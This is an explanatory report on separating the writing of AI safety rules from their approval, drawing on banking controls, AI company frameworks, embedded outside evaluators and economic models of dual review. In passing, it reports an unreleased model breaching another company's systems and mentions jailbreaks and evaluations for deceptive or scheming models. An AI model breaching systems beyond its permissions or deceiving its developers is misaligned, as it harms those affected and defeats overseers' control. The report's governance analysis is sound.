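# Separating the Authors of AI Safety Rules from Their Approvers

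## What does it mean to separate writing a safety rule from approving it?

A safety rule is any instruction or setting that determines what an AI system may do. For example, a bank may tell its AI assistant not to recommend particular shares, and a school may set its AI tutoring program to refuse to write whole essays. Someone drafts each rule, and someone decides whether it takes effect. In a small company, one person often does both. Separation of duties means that no one can both write a rule and put it into effect alone.

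Treasuries and banks have long used this kind of separation to protect money, and computer security adopted it from them. Using it for AI rules requires the further assumption that a safeguard against theft and tampering will also produce better rules.

### The kinds of safety rule

Policy text is the most familiar kind of safety rule. People write it for other people, as when a company lists what customers may not do with its product. A model specification describes how the model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Separate usage policies complement it by setting out how people should use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's own wording, which Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* reproduces.

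A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model ahead of the user's messages. A classifier is a model that scores a message for a particular kind of content, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold. The threshold is as much a rule as a written instruction, because moving it changes which messages get an answer. Security engineers already treat settings this way. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a firewall's filtering rules as security-relevant information, which only authorized staff should be able to access.

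An imaginary pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website with the rule "do not give dosing advice to anyone who appears to be under 18". The rule exists in two versions. One is a line in the system prompt, which the language model interprets anew in every conversation. The other is a classifier that estimates the probability that a minor is asking about a dose. When the estimate passes a threshold, such as 0.8, the system withholds the answer and refers the customer to a pharmacist.

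The two versions can produce different results. A customer who writes "my mum says I can take two of these, is that right?" could be fifteen or thirty. The model may take the sentence as a sign that the customer is young and decline to answer, while the classifier scores it 0.6 and does not block the answer. Either version can stop an answer, so a person who approves only the line in the prompt has approved only part of the rule.

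### The life of a rule

The pharmacy's rule might begin with a transcript in which the chatbot told a thirteen-year-old how many sleeping tablets to take. A pharmacist on the chatbot team drafts the line for the system prompt. An engineer trains the classifier and proposes a threshold. Before such a change goes live, NIST asks for an impact analysis by people able to understand both the system and the consequences. It also offers a separate test environment as an additional safeguard. For the pharmacy, this could mean replaying old conversations with the new rule switched on.

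Colleagues then review the draft and offer advice, but only an approver can keep the rule out of the product by refusing it. NIST expects the organization to document the decision, and describes automated tools that block a change until it has the designated approvals. If a board makes the decision, NIST recommends including security and privacy specialists, because changes to settings can have unintended effects on security and privacy.

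Release needs its own check because an engineer still has to install the sentence and number that the approver agreed to. For selected components, NIST proposes that two qualified people determine whether the change correctly implements what the approver accepted. Without this check, an engineer could retrain the classifier after the approval, or type 0.08 instead of 0.8, and the earlier review would not catch either.

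Monitoring continues for as long as the rule is in use. Payment fraud is a close parallel, because banks write rules that flag suspicious transfers much as the pharmacy's classifier flags suspicious conversations. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) requires commercial banks to document the rules they use to identify suspicious behavior, and to train fraud staff to set and update those rules, monitor the resulting exceptions, and identify false positives. Each bank's board approves the overarching digital payments policy and reviews it at least once a year.

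Organizations also revise and withdraw rules. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify its principles on how assistants should relate to teenagers and remove outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes the rest of the update as "a few other small changes and copy edits". Even a copy edit may need approval, because a model interprets the text and a softer verb may change what the model does. NIST lets each organization decide which types of change fall under formal control.

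Every added step takes time. NIST advises organizations to consider the risk of delay before they require two people's consent for actions that may be needed immediately to protect public safety. It also describes an emergency override that leaves an audit record. If the pharmacy's chatbot starts recommending a lethal dose, the engineer on duty should be able to tighten the rule immediately and seek approval afterwards.

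### Author, approver, policy owner and auditor

The author is the person or team that drafts a rule or a change to it. At the pharmacy, the pharmacist and the engineer share this role. The approver is the person or body that must consent before the rule takes effect, perhaps the chain's clinical safety lead. Banks call the author the "maker" and the approver the "checker".

The policy owner is responsible for the rule for as long as it exists, including revising and withdrawing it. If the head of pharmacy services owns the dosing rule, that person has to notice when a medicine's recommended dose changes, even if the author and the approver moved to other work long ago.

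An auditor examines whether the process works and has no say in whether a particular rule takes effect. Under the core principles that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes and bank supervisors apply worldwide, a bank's internal auditors assess whether its policies and controls are effective and whether staff comply with them. The auditors answer to the board or its audit committee. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* places internal audit third among three "lines of defence", behind the business units and the risk and compliance functions, and provides that responsibility for control does not transfer from one line to the next. If the pharmacy followed that provision, whoever wrote a bad draft would remain answerable for it after the approver had signed.

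One person can hold two of these roles. The policy owner may well be the approver, or sometimes the author. But under separation of duties, the same person can't both write and approve a change. An approver who rewrites the pharmacy's line before signing it has become its author, and nobody else has checked the new wording.

### From the counter-roll to computer security

*Accounting control* (Mepham, 1986) traces the word "control" to the "counter-roll", a duplicate record used to validate the entries on the first roll. The Exchequer, the royal treasury of medieval England, used an elaborate form of this method. A teller who received money wrote a bill on parchment and threw it down a pipe to another room, where officials cut the sum as notches into a wooden tally and a clerk compared the tally with the entry in his own book. The officials then split the tally, gave one half to the payer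 and kept the other. The judge Sir Geoffrey Gilbert, whom Mepham quotes, explained that one office charged debtors and another took their money because officials who did both could collude with a debtor to settle for less than he owed.

Auditors turned such practices into a professional doctrine in the twentieth century, but they disagreed about how much it should cover. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as measures to safeguard a company's assets and check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) describes how the institute widened the definition in 1949 to include operational efficiency and adherence to management's policies. Critics objected that this could increase auditors' legal liability, and in 1958 the profession again confined its main duty to controls that bear on the reliability of financial data. Approving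 a safety rule is closer to checking how a business is run than to checking its figures, and the people with the most experience of checking figures were reluctant to take on that broader job.

Banks apply the idea to single transactions when one employee enters a payment and another confirms it. The BIS calls such measures the "four-eyes principle", which also covers cross-checking, double signatures and dual control of assets.

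In computing, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among their design principles in 1975, reasoning that a lock that needs two keys stays secure if one is lost or misused. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the commercial tradition into computing in 1987. They argued that military security was mainly about keeping secrets, while companies cared more about preventing fraud and error in their data. Their model bars anyone who may certify a procedure from also running it. Their paper prompted a workshop on data integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

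NIST's catalogue now lists the principle as control AC-5. An organization identifies the duties that need separate people and then defines access rights to match, so that the separation doesn't depend on people choosing to respect it. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risk in software supply chains, applies AC-5 to programming. A company can deny contracted developers the right to move code they wrote into the live product. The same access rights would work for a system prompt or a threshold, which engineers can store and release like code.

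### What a split can prevent

NIST states a narrow purpose for AC-5, which is to address the abuse of authorized privileges and "malevolent activity without collusion". Companies usually hope for more. Citigroup recommends dual approval to its business customers and says it protects against stolen passwords and employee fraud, but also against processing errors such as a mistyped account number. A company that separates the writing of AI rules from their approval may want to prevent unauthorized changes, honest mistakes, or decisions biased by a conflict of interest, and the approver would have to do very different things to prevent each.

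Suppose an intruder with an employee's password tries to delete the dosing line from the pharmacy's system prompt. If the software requires confirmation from a second account, the deletion fails unless the second person joins in or confirms without looking. That person doesn't need to know medicine, only that nobody at the pharmacy asked for the deletion. A second person's approval is therefore enough to guard against unauthorized changes unless the two people collude, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

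An approver needs expertise to catch honest mistakes in a safety rule. Someone who checks a payment can compare the account number on the screen with the one on the invoice, but a new safety rule has no equivalent document to check it against. The pharmacist who drafted the dosing rule was thinking of teenagers and sleeping tablets, and forgot the sixteen-year-old with asthma who asks how many puffs of an inhaler to take. A lawyer from another department who signs the draft will probably miss this too, because noticing it requires knowing who asks pharmacies about doses and why. For the same reason, BIS expects supervisors to confirm that a bank's control staff have enough expertise and authority to act as a check on the business.

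Competence does not help if the approver would rather not find the problem. Suppose the chatbot team earns a bonus for every conversation that ends without a referral to a pharmacist. The team proposes a threshold of 0.95, at which the classifier rarely intervenes. A second pharmacist on the same bonus plan can see the consequences but has a reason to approve the threshold anyway. The BIS principles therefore recommend that the pay of control staff not depend on the business lines they oversee.

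A conflict of interest can also make an approver too cautious. A compliance department that is blamed when a chatbot gives a harmful answer, but not when it turns away an asthmatic teenager, will tend to approve rules that block too much, even if the department is independent of whoever wrote them. US bank supervisors ask for "effective challenge", which combines expertise, independence and standing. Reviewers with all three are hard to find because the people who understand a rule best have often worked on it.

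### What counts as a better rule

Mepham draws from the Exchequer the principle that a roll and counter-roll can be validly compared only if they rest on a common basis. The principle also applies to approval. If the pharmacist takes "dosing advice" to mean any mention of a quantity, and the approver takes it to mean a personal recommendation, the approver has approved a different rule from the one the pharmacist wrote.

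Rule quality is how well a rule states what its makers intended, and how well decisions made under it match that intention. It has four parts, and the pharmacy could measure each of them.

| Part of rule quality | What the pharmacy could count |
|---|---|
| Clear intention | How often several pharmacists, working separately, agree on what the rule requires in borderline conversations |
| Consistent application | How often the chatbot's decision changes when testers repeat or rephrase the same question |
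| Harmful cases missed | Of the test conversations that call for a refusal, the share that the chatbot answers |
| Harmless cases blocked | Of the test conversations that call for an answer, the share that the chatbot refuses |

The dosing rule would probably do badly on the first count. It leaves unclear what makes someone "appear" to be under 18 and whether repeating the text on a packet counts as advice. A mother who asks about a dose for her six-year-old is an adult, so the wording permits an answer, but the rule's author may not have considered this case.

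One of the four counts can also improve while another gets worse. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines is perfectly consistent and misses no harmful questions, but it blocks all the harmless ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold usually means it misses fewer harmful cases but blocks more harmless ones. Tests can't determine how many refusals of harmless questions are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous answer, so the policy owner has to decide.

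The last two counts also depend on where the right answers come from. Refusing the sixteen-year-old with asthma is correct under the rule's wording, but given the pharmacy's purpose, it counts as a harmless case blocked and perhaps as a dangerous refusal. Testers who take their right answers from the wording will never find a mistake in it. The policy owner therefore needs to write down the intended outcome for a range of cases, including awkward ones such as the inhaler and the six-year-old, before anyone sees how the chatbot handles them.

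## Who writes and who approves safety rules at AI companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. These frameworks generally identify who decides whether to release such a model. The companies publish much less about who approves system prompts, classifier thresholds and other rules for ordinary conversations.

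Somebody has to approve a framework's text, and later somebody has to approve each release under it. A company can separate author from approver carefully at one of these steps and hardly at all at the other.

### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its current rules for dangerous capabilities in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. The rules, called the *Preparedness Framework*, set two thresholds, High and Critical, for a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, uses this report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and describes how well the safeguards against each one work.

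The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision, so the group cannot stop a release by itself. It does settle some preliminary questions, such as whether the framework covers a borderline model. Under the framework's appendix on roles, the group also makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and Leadership decides on them.

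The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Still, every foundation director except Kolter also sits on the company's board, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff.

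On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is unusually specific about who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

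The passage headed "Update and approval process" doesn't name anyone who must approve a change, so an executive could both propose and approve one without breaking any rule in it. It is also unclear how much staff the preparedness team, one of the listed authors, still has. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

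OpenAI announced on August 18 that it is rewriting the older 2025 framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had promised in the 2025 text to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but on September 1 its *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for cybersecurity under that same text. Not For Private Gain criticizes the 2025 text for not specifying any safeguards for that level. Whoever approved Astra's safeguards therefore had no written standard to compare them with.

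The rewrite may also move approval earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company is working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. It centers on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's own experts draft each report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and this criticism and make the final decision. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback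 to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the company's directors. The drafters therefore cannot easily keep their colleagues' objections from the people above them.

For most reports, the board and the Trust learn of the decision only after the two executives have made it. However, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead when "marginal risk" plays a major role in it. The marginal risk argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this requirement as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. The policy does not name anyone to determine whether the argument has played a major role, so the two executives who would otherwise decide alone presumably make that judgment.

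Another clause avoids this problem. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each find that the omissions are important, so none of them can block that finding alone.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. This is the clearest separation of author and approver in any of the three companies' frameworks, although the Trust's agreement isn't required. The separation is weakened somewhat because the officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases and approves releases under it. The officer can therefore propose a vague clause, which the board accepts in good faith, and later decide what it means.

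The board also has many revisions to read. Anthropic (2026) lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 between February 24 and May 26, 2026, and version 3.4 followed six weeks later. Some revisions only clarified wording, but version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, for a model that reaches one. The company cannot release the model generally until an internal governance function finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Because these are only examples,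 outsiders cannot tell which body would decide in a particular case, or whether its members helped to build the model.

| Decision | Who drafts | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 15, 2025) | Staff who compile the two reports | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI Leadership | Safety and Security Committee |
| Change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 28, 2026) | Any of seven listed officers or groups | Legal department runs the process | Not named | Two boards or committees oversee material changes, with no veto stated |
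| Risk Report under Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) | Internal experts | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Change to Anthropic's policy (same version) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board | Not named |
| General release under Google DeepMind's framework (version 3, September 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | Not named | An internal governance function | Not named |

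At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives who also answer for the company's commercial results usually make the final decision on releases. They don't write the reports they approve, so they can catch the writers' mistakes. They are less likely to catch a mistake that everyone in the company has a financial reason to overlook.

### Everyday behavior, prompts and thresholds

Whether a rule goes through one of these chains depends partly on which document the company puts it in. Until April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered political persuasion. The current version leaves persuasion to the Model Spec, to bans on using its products for political campaigning, and to investigations of misuse. The Safety Advisory Group therefore no longer has to judge a model's persuasive abilities under that framework before release. In May 2026, "harmful manipulation" reappeared in the Frontier Governance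 Framework, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

Anthropic's scaling policy similarly covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate documents such as its Usage Policy. The scaling policy mentions Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, only as a standard for checking other work. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records for, among other things, training that departs from the constitution. This search could detect violations of the constitution, but it would not reveal mistakes in the constitution itself. The policy's approval steps do not cover the constitution, and OpenAI's two frameworks do not assign anyone to approve the Model Spec.

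Both texts are public, so outsiders can criticize the rules. Anyone can compare the Model Spec before and after the August 2026 changes on teenagers, but that doesn't show who approved the new wording, who objected, or whether the approver tested it on a model.

Responsibility for classifier thresholds is even harder to trace. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and allows exemptions for trusted users. It can change the specifics as long as the protection stays as strong, and it reports updates in its Risk Reports. So the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve an account of the overall protection. The policy does not identify who would move a threshold from, say, 0.8 to 0.9, or anyone who must agree to the change.

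System prompts can change even faster. In October 2024, Anthropic published safeguard plans, which it described as non-binding, for responding to a new "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model breaks its rules. Staff would retrain the classifiers, and if they could not fix the problem immediately, they could adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety constraints. This resembles the pharmacy engineer's emergency change, but the plans do not mention anyone who would approve the new prompt afterwards. They did require authorization from several people and mandatory code review for production code, to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A prompt stored with that code might get the same review, but this is unclear from the plans.

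Companies have reasons not to publish these details. Publishing an exact threshold would help people stay just below it, and a list of approvers for every prompt would soon be out of date. An unpublished approval process may still be strict, although unauthorized changes to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot in 2025 showed that xAI's was not. For everyday rules, outsiders mostly have to trust that different people write and approve them.

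### What laws and standards ask

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring separate roles. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing the most severe risks at board level, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that it works. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the business activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. OpenAI assigns the oversight role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited.

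These provisions separate people with different interests at the top of a company, but they don't require a second person to approve each safety rule. A product team could write and install a new threshold on its own even if the company had filled all four roles correctly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. They must also publish any material changes, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. The law doesn't specify who drafts or approves the framework, but a company that breaks its own framework can face penalties.

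This gives companies a reason to promise less, and Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has done so. The campaign calls the Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. It says the older text makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining whether safeguards suffice, while the newer one does not. It also objects that under the newer text OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the older one commits it to working with third parties. That difference is smaller than it looks, because the older commitment applies only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants third-party testing and the testing is available. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document refers readers to it for details of who decides on releases.

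ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization, is more general. It requires top management to establish an AI policy and assign responsibilities, and it requires impartial internal audits. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, it does not list segregation of duties among its controls. A company could therefore assign one manager to both write and approve its AI policy and still meet the AI standard.

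### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release.
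- An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

The accord contained no dates. The White House published the first deadlines on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and is to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are all voluntary, and no deadline applies to the auditors'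 findings.

The internal team and the board committee mainly check compliance. The team checks whether a control runs as the company intended, and the committee's task for January is to review whether the company has kept its commitments. An external auditor who asks whether a control works might go further and conclude that its design is at fault, because a control can run exactly as designed and still miss a dangerous model. The accord lets the companies and the auditors they hire decide how broadly to ask that question.

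The minimum standards come closest to being new safety rules, and the companies will write them. The published commitments do not require anyone other than the authors to approve the standards. A company could also agree on terms with an auditor in December, a month before the standards are due.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader role for auditors, who would verify a company's claims and then judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The standards auditors use determine what they can find. To notice that the pharmacy's dosing rule fails the sixteen-year-old with asthma, an auditor would need a standard that the pharmacy did not write. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria, inspect governance records and interview staff, which would help them find out who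 approved a rule and on what evidence.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's scaling policy already lets outsiders challenge its reasoning. Under version 3.4, external reviewers assess a Risk Report's evidence, state where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce risk. They may publish their criticism if it discloses no confidential information. About once a year, a separate third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not assess the outcomes. Anthropic does not need approval from either kind of reviewer. The external reviewers have 30 days to comment on a report that the two executives have normally already approved, although Anthropic hopes future reviews will finish before the board and the Trust consider the report.

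In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published such a review of Anthropic's February report. The review covered the report's argument about the risk of models automating AI research. METR issued an original and an updated version, and the updated one anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Anthropic then brought evaluators into the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

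In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms of access differ, and all are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

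Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but pays only for computing and equipment. Transluce controls the content of its report, though OpenAI sees it before publication and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

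Apollo Research, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

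METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. This looks much like contract work to Mowshowitz.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, but it also means a company may release a model before the public learns of an unfavorable finding.

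The limits on talking to employees may matter more than the redactions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Conversations with employees are probably the best evidence of how a rule came about, because a finished policy rarely records the objections its author rejected.

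None of the published terms gives evaluators the right to reject a safety rule or block a release, but their findings can still reach someone who has that right. Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, including any evidence that the company removes from the public version.

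## Does a second person's approval reduce errors?

A second approver can catch a faulty rule that the first one missed, but can also turn down a good one. Each may also read less carefully because the other is checking too. Economists have modeled these effects, and researchers have watched pairs of people check each other's decisions in laboratories and hospitals. None of the work described here concerned AI rules.

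### Two approvers in a row

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; journal version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz assume that every reviewer accepts good projects more often than bad ones but still rejects some good ones and accepts some bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval from two reviewers in turn. In a polyarchy, either reviewer's approval is enough, so a project that the first rejects gets a second chance. If the reviewers are equally strict in both systems, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

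Suppose a company requires two people to approve each safety rule. Its staff draft 100 rules, of which 20 are faulty, and a careful first approver passes 95% of the sound rules and 40% of the faulty ones. That leaves 76 sound rules and 8 faulty ones, so 9.5% of the remaining rules are faulty. If the second approver is equally skilled and makes mistakes independently of the first, an average of 72.2 sound rules and 3.2 faulty ones pass both reviews, which lowers the faulty share to 4.2%.

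The second approver has stopped 4.8 faulty rules and blocked 3.8 sound ones. Leaving aside the approver's time, this is worthwhile if a faulty rule does at least four-fifths as much harm as a sound rule does good. A third approver would stop only 1.9 more faulty rules and block another 3.6 sound ones, which is worthwhile only if a faulty rule does almost twice as much harm as a sound one does good. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz work out the best number of reviewers by weighing both kinds of error against the cost of more evaluation.

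In the 1985 model, a rejected project earns nothing, but rejecting a safety rule leaves the old rule in force, which may be worse than the rejected one. If the pharmacy's approvers reject the dosing rule because it overlooks asthma inhalers, the chatbot may go on telling thirteen-year-olds how many sleeping tablets to take.

### Shared mistakes and reduced effort

The fall from 8 faulty rules to 3.2 assumes that the two approvers' errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same rules, the second approver catches fewer of the faulty rules that the first missed. If the second approver misses three-quarters of them, 6 take effect, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, all 8 do. Two pharmacists with the same training may both think of sleeping tablets and forget inhalers, and an AI system used as a second checker may forget them too.

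Approvers may also work differently when they know someone else is checking. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, reviewers in a hierarchy were less strict than those in a polyarchy. The first reviewer in a hierarchy knows the second will look again, and the second knows the first has already removed some bad projects. Being less strict is reasonable if they set their standards together for the good of the organization, but it causes trouble if each reads less carefully and relies on the other to catch errors. If each passes 70% of the faulty rules they review, 9.8 of the 20 take effect, which is more than with one careful approver.

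The author may rely on the approver too. Suppose an author who expects a check drafts 30 faulty rules instead of 20, and a single careful approver lets 12 through. That is still fewer than the 20 that would take effect with a careful author and no approver. At that rate, the author would have to draft 50 faulty rules before approval stopped helping.

| Arrangement | Sound rules approved | Faulty rules approved | Faulty share of approved rules |
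|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| One careful approver | 76 | 8 | 9.5% |
| Two careful approvers, independent errors | 72.2 | 3.2 | 4.2% |
| Two careful approvers, identical errors | 76 | 8 | 9.5% |
| Two approvers who rely on each other (each still passes 95% of sound rules) | 72.2 | 9.8 | 12.0% |
| One careful approver, author who drafts 30 faulty rules | 66.5 | 12 | 15.3% |

These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on them. Sah and Stiglitz's results also depend on their assumptions. If reviewers' standards are fixed, a worse batch of projects favors the hierarchy. But in an example where reviewers adjust their standards, the polyarchy earns more when fewer than half of the projects are good. So a company can't conclude from a run of bad drafts alone that every rule needs two signatures.

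### Why an approver signs without checking

An approver may have the right to refuse a rule and still have little influence over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make decisions, from real authority, actual control over them. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until someone studies them, and some would be very bad for one or both of them. Each person decides how much effort to spend studying the projects.

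If the superior learns the facts, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his own favorite, and it is rational for her to approve it without checking. Their interests partly overlap, so his proposal benefits her on average, whereas refusing would leave her with nothing and choosing a different project blindly could be disastrous.

Her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

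E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here E is the probability that she is informed, e is the probability that he is, and B is the value to her of her favorite project. She gets a fraction α of that value from his favorite.

Suppose the pharmacy's clinical safety lead can properly study one rule in five, while the author understands nine in ten. The lead's judgment then determines 20% of the outcomes and the author's determines 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act. If α is 0.9, the lead gets about 85% of the best possible result. If α is 0.3, perhaps because the author earns a bonus for avoiding referrals to pharmacists, the lead gets about 42%, even though her formal authority is the same.

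The more decisions a superior has to make, the less she can learn about each one. But if she studies every rule closely, an author who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behavior. Guarding a system prompt against unauthorized changes resembles preventing embezzlement. Working out what a good dosing rule would say is more like their own model, in which closer checking can produce worse drafts.

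An author whose interests differ widely from the approver's may also withhold information that would make checking easier. But the approver can sometimes insist on getting it. In a variant of the model where some projects would harm the superior and the subordinate can prove which ones, she can refuse to sign until he rules those out. The safety lead could likewise refuse any draft without test results for children and for people with asthma. She would still need to know enough to notice if the tests left out an important group.

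### When both people can gain from a bad decision

The approver in the model knows too little. Experiments on bribery test a different problem, where both people know a decision is harmful but stand to profit from it.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 participants in Munich for a ten-round game. A briber could send money to an official, who could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favor. The favor cost the official 4 units and gave the briber 16, but it took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In some versions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute, and then either could block the deal.

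Adding a second official made corruption more common. Single officials completed 25% of possible deals, while pairs completed 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two officials had each decided independently, with a 25% chance of going through with a deal, pairs would have completed only about 6%.

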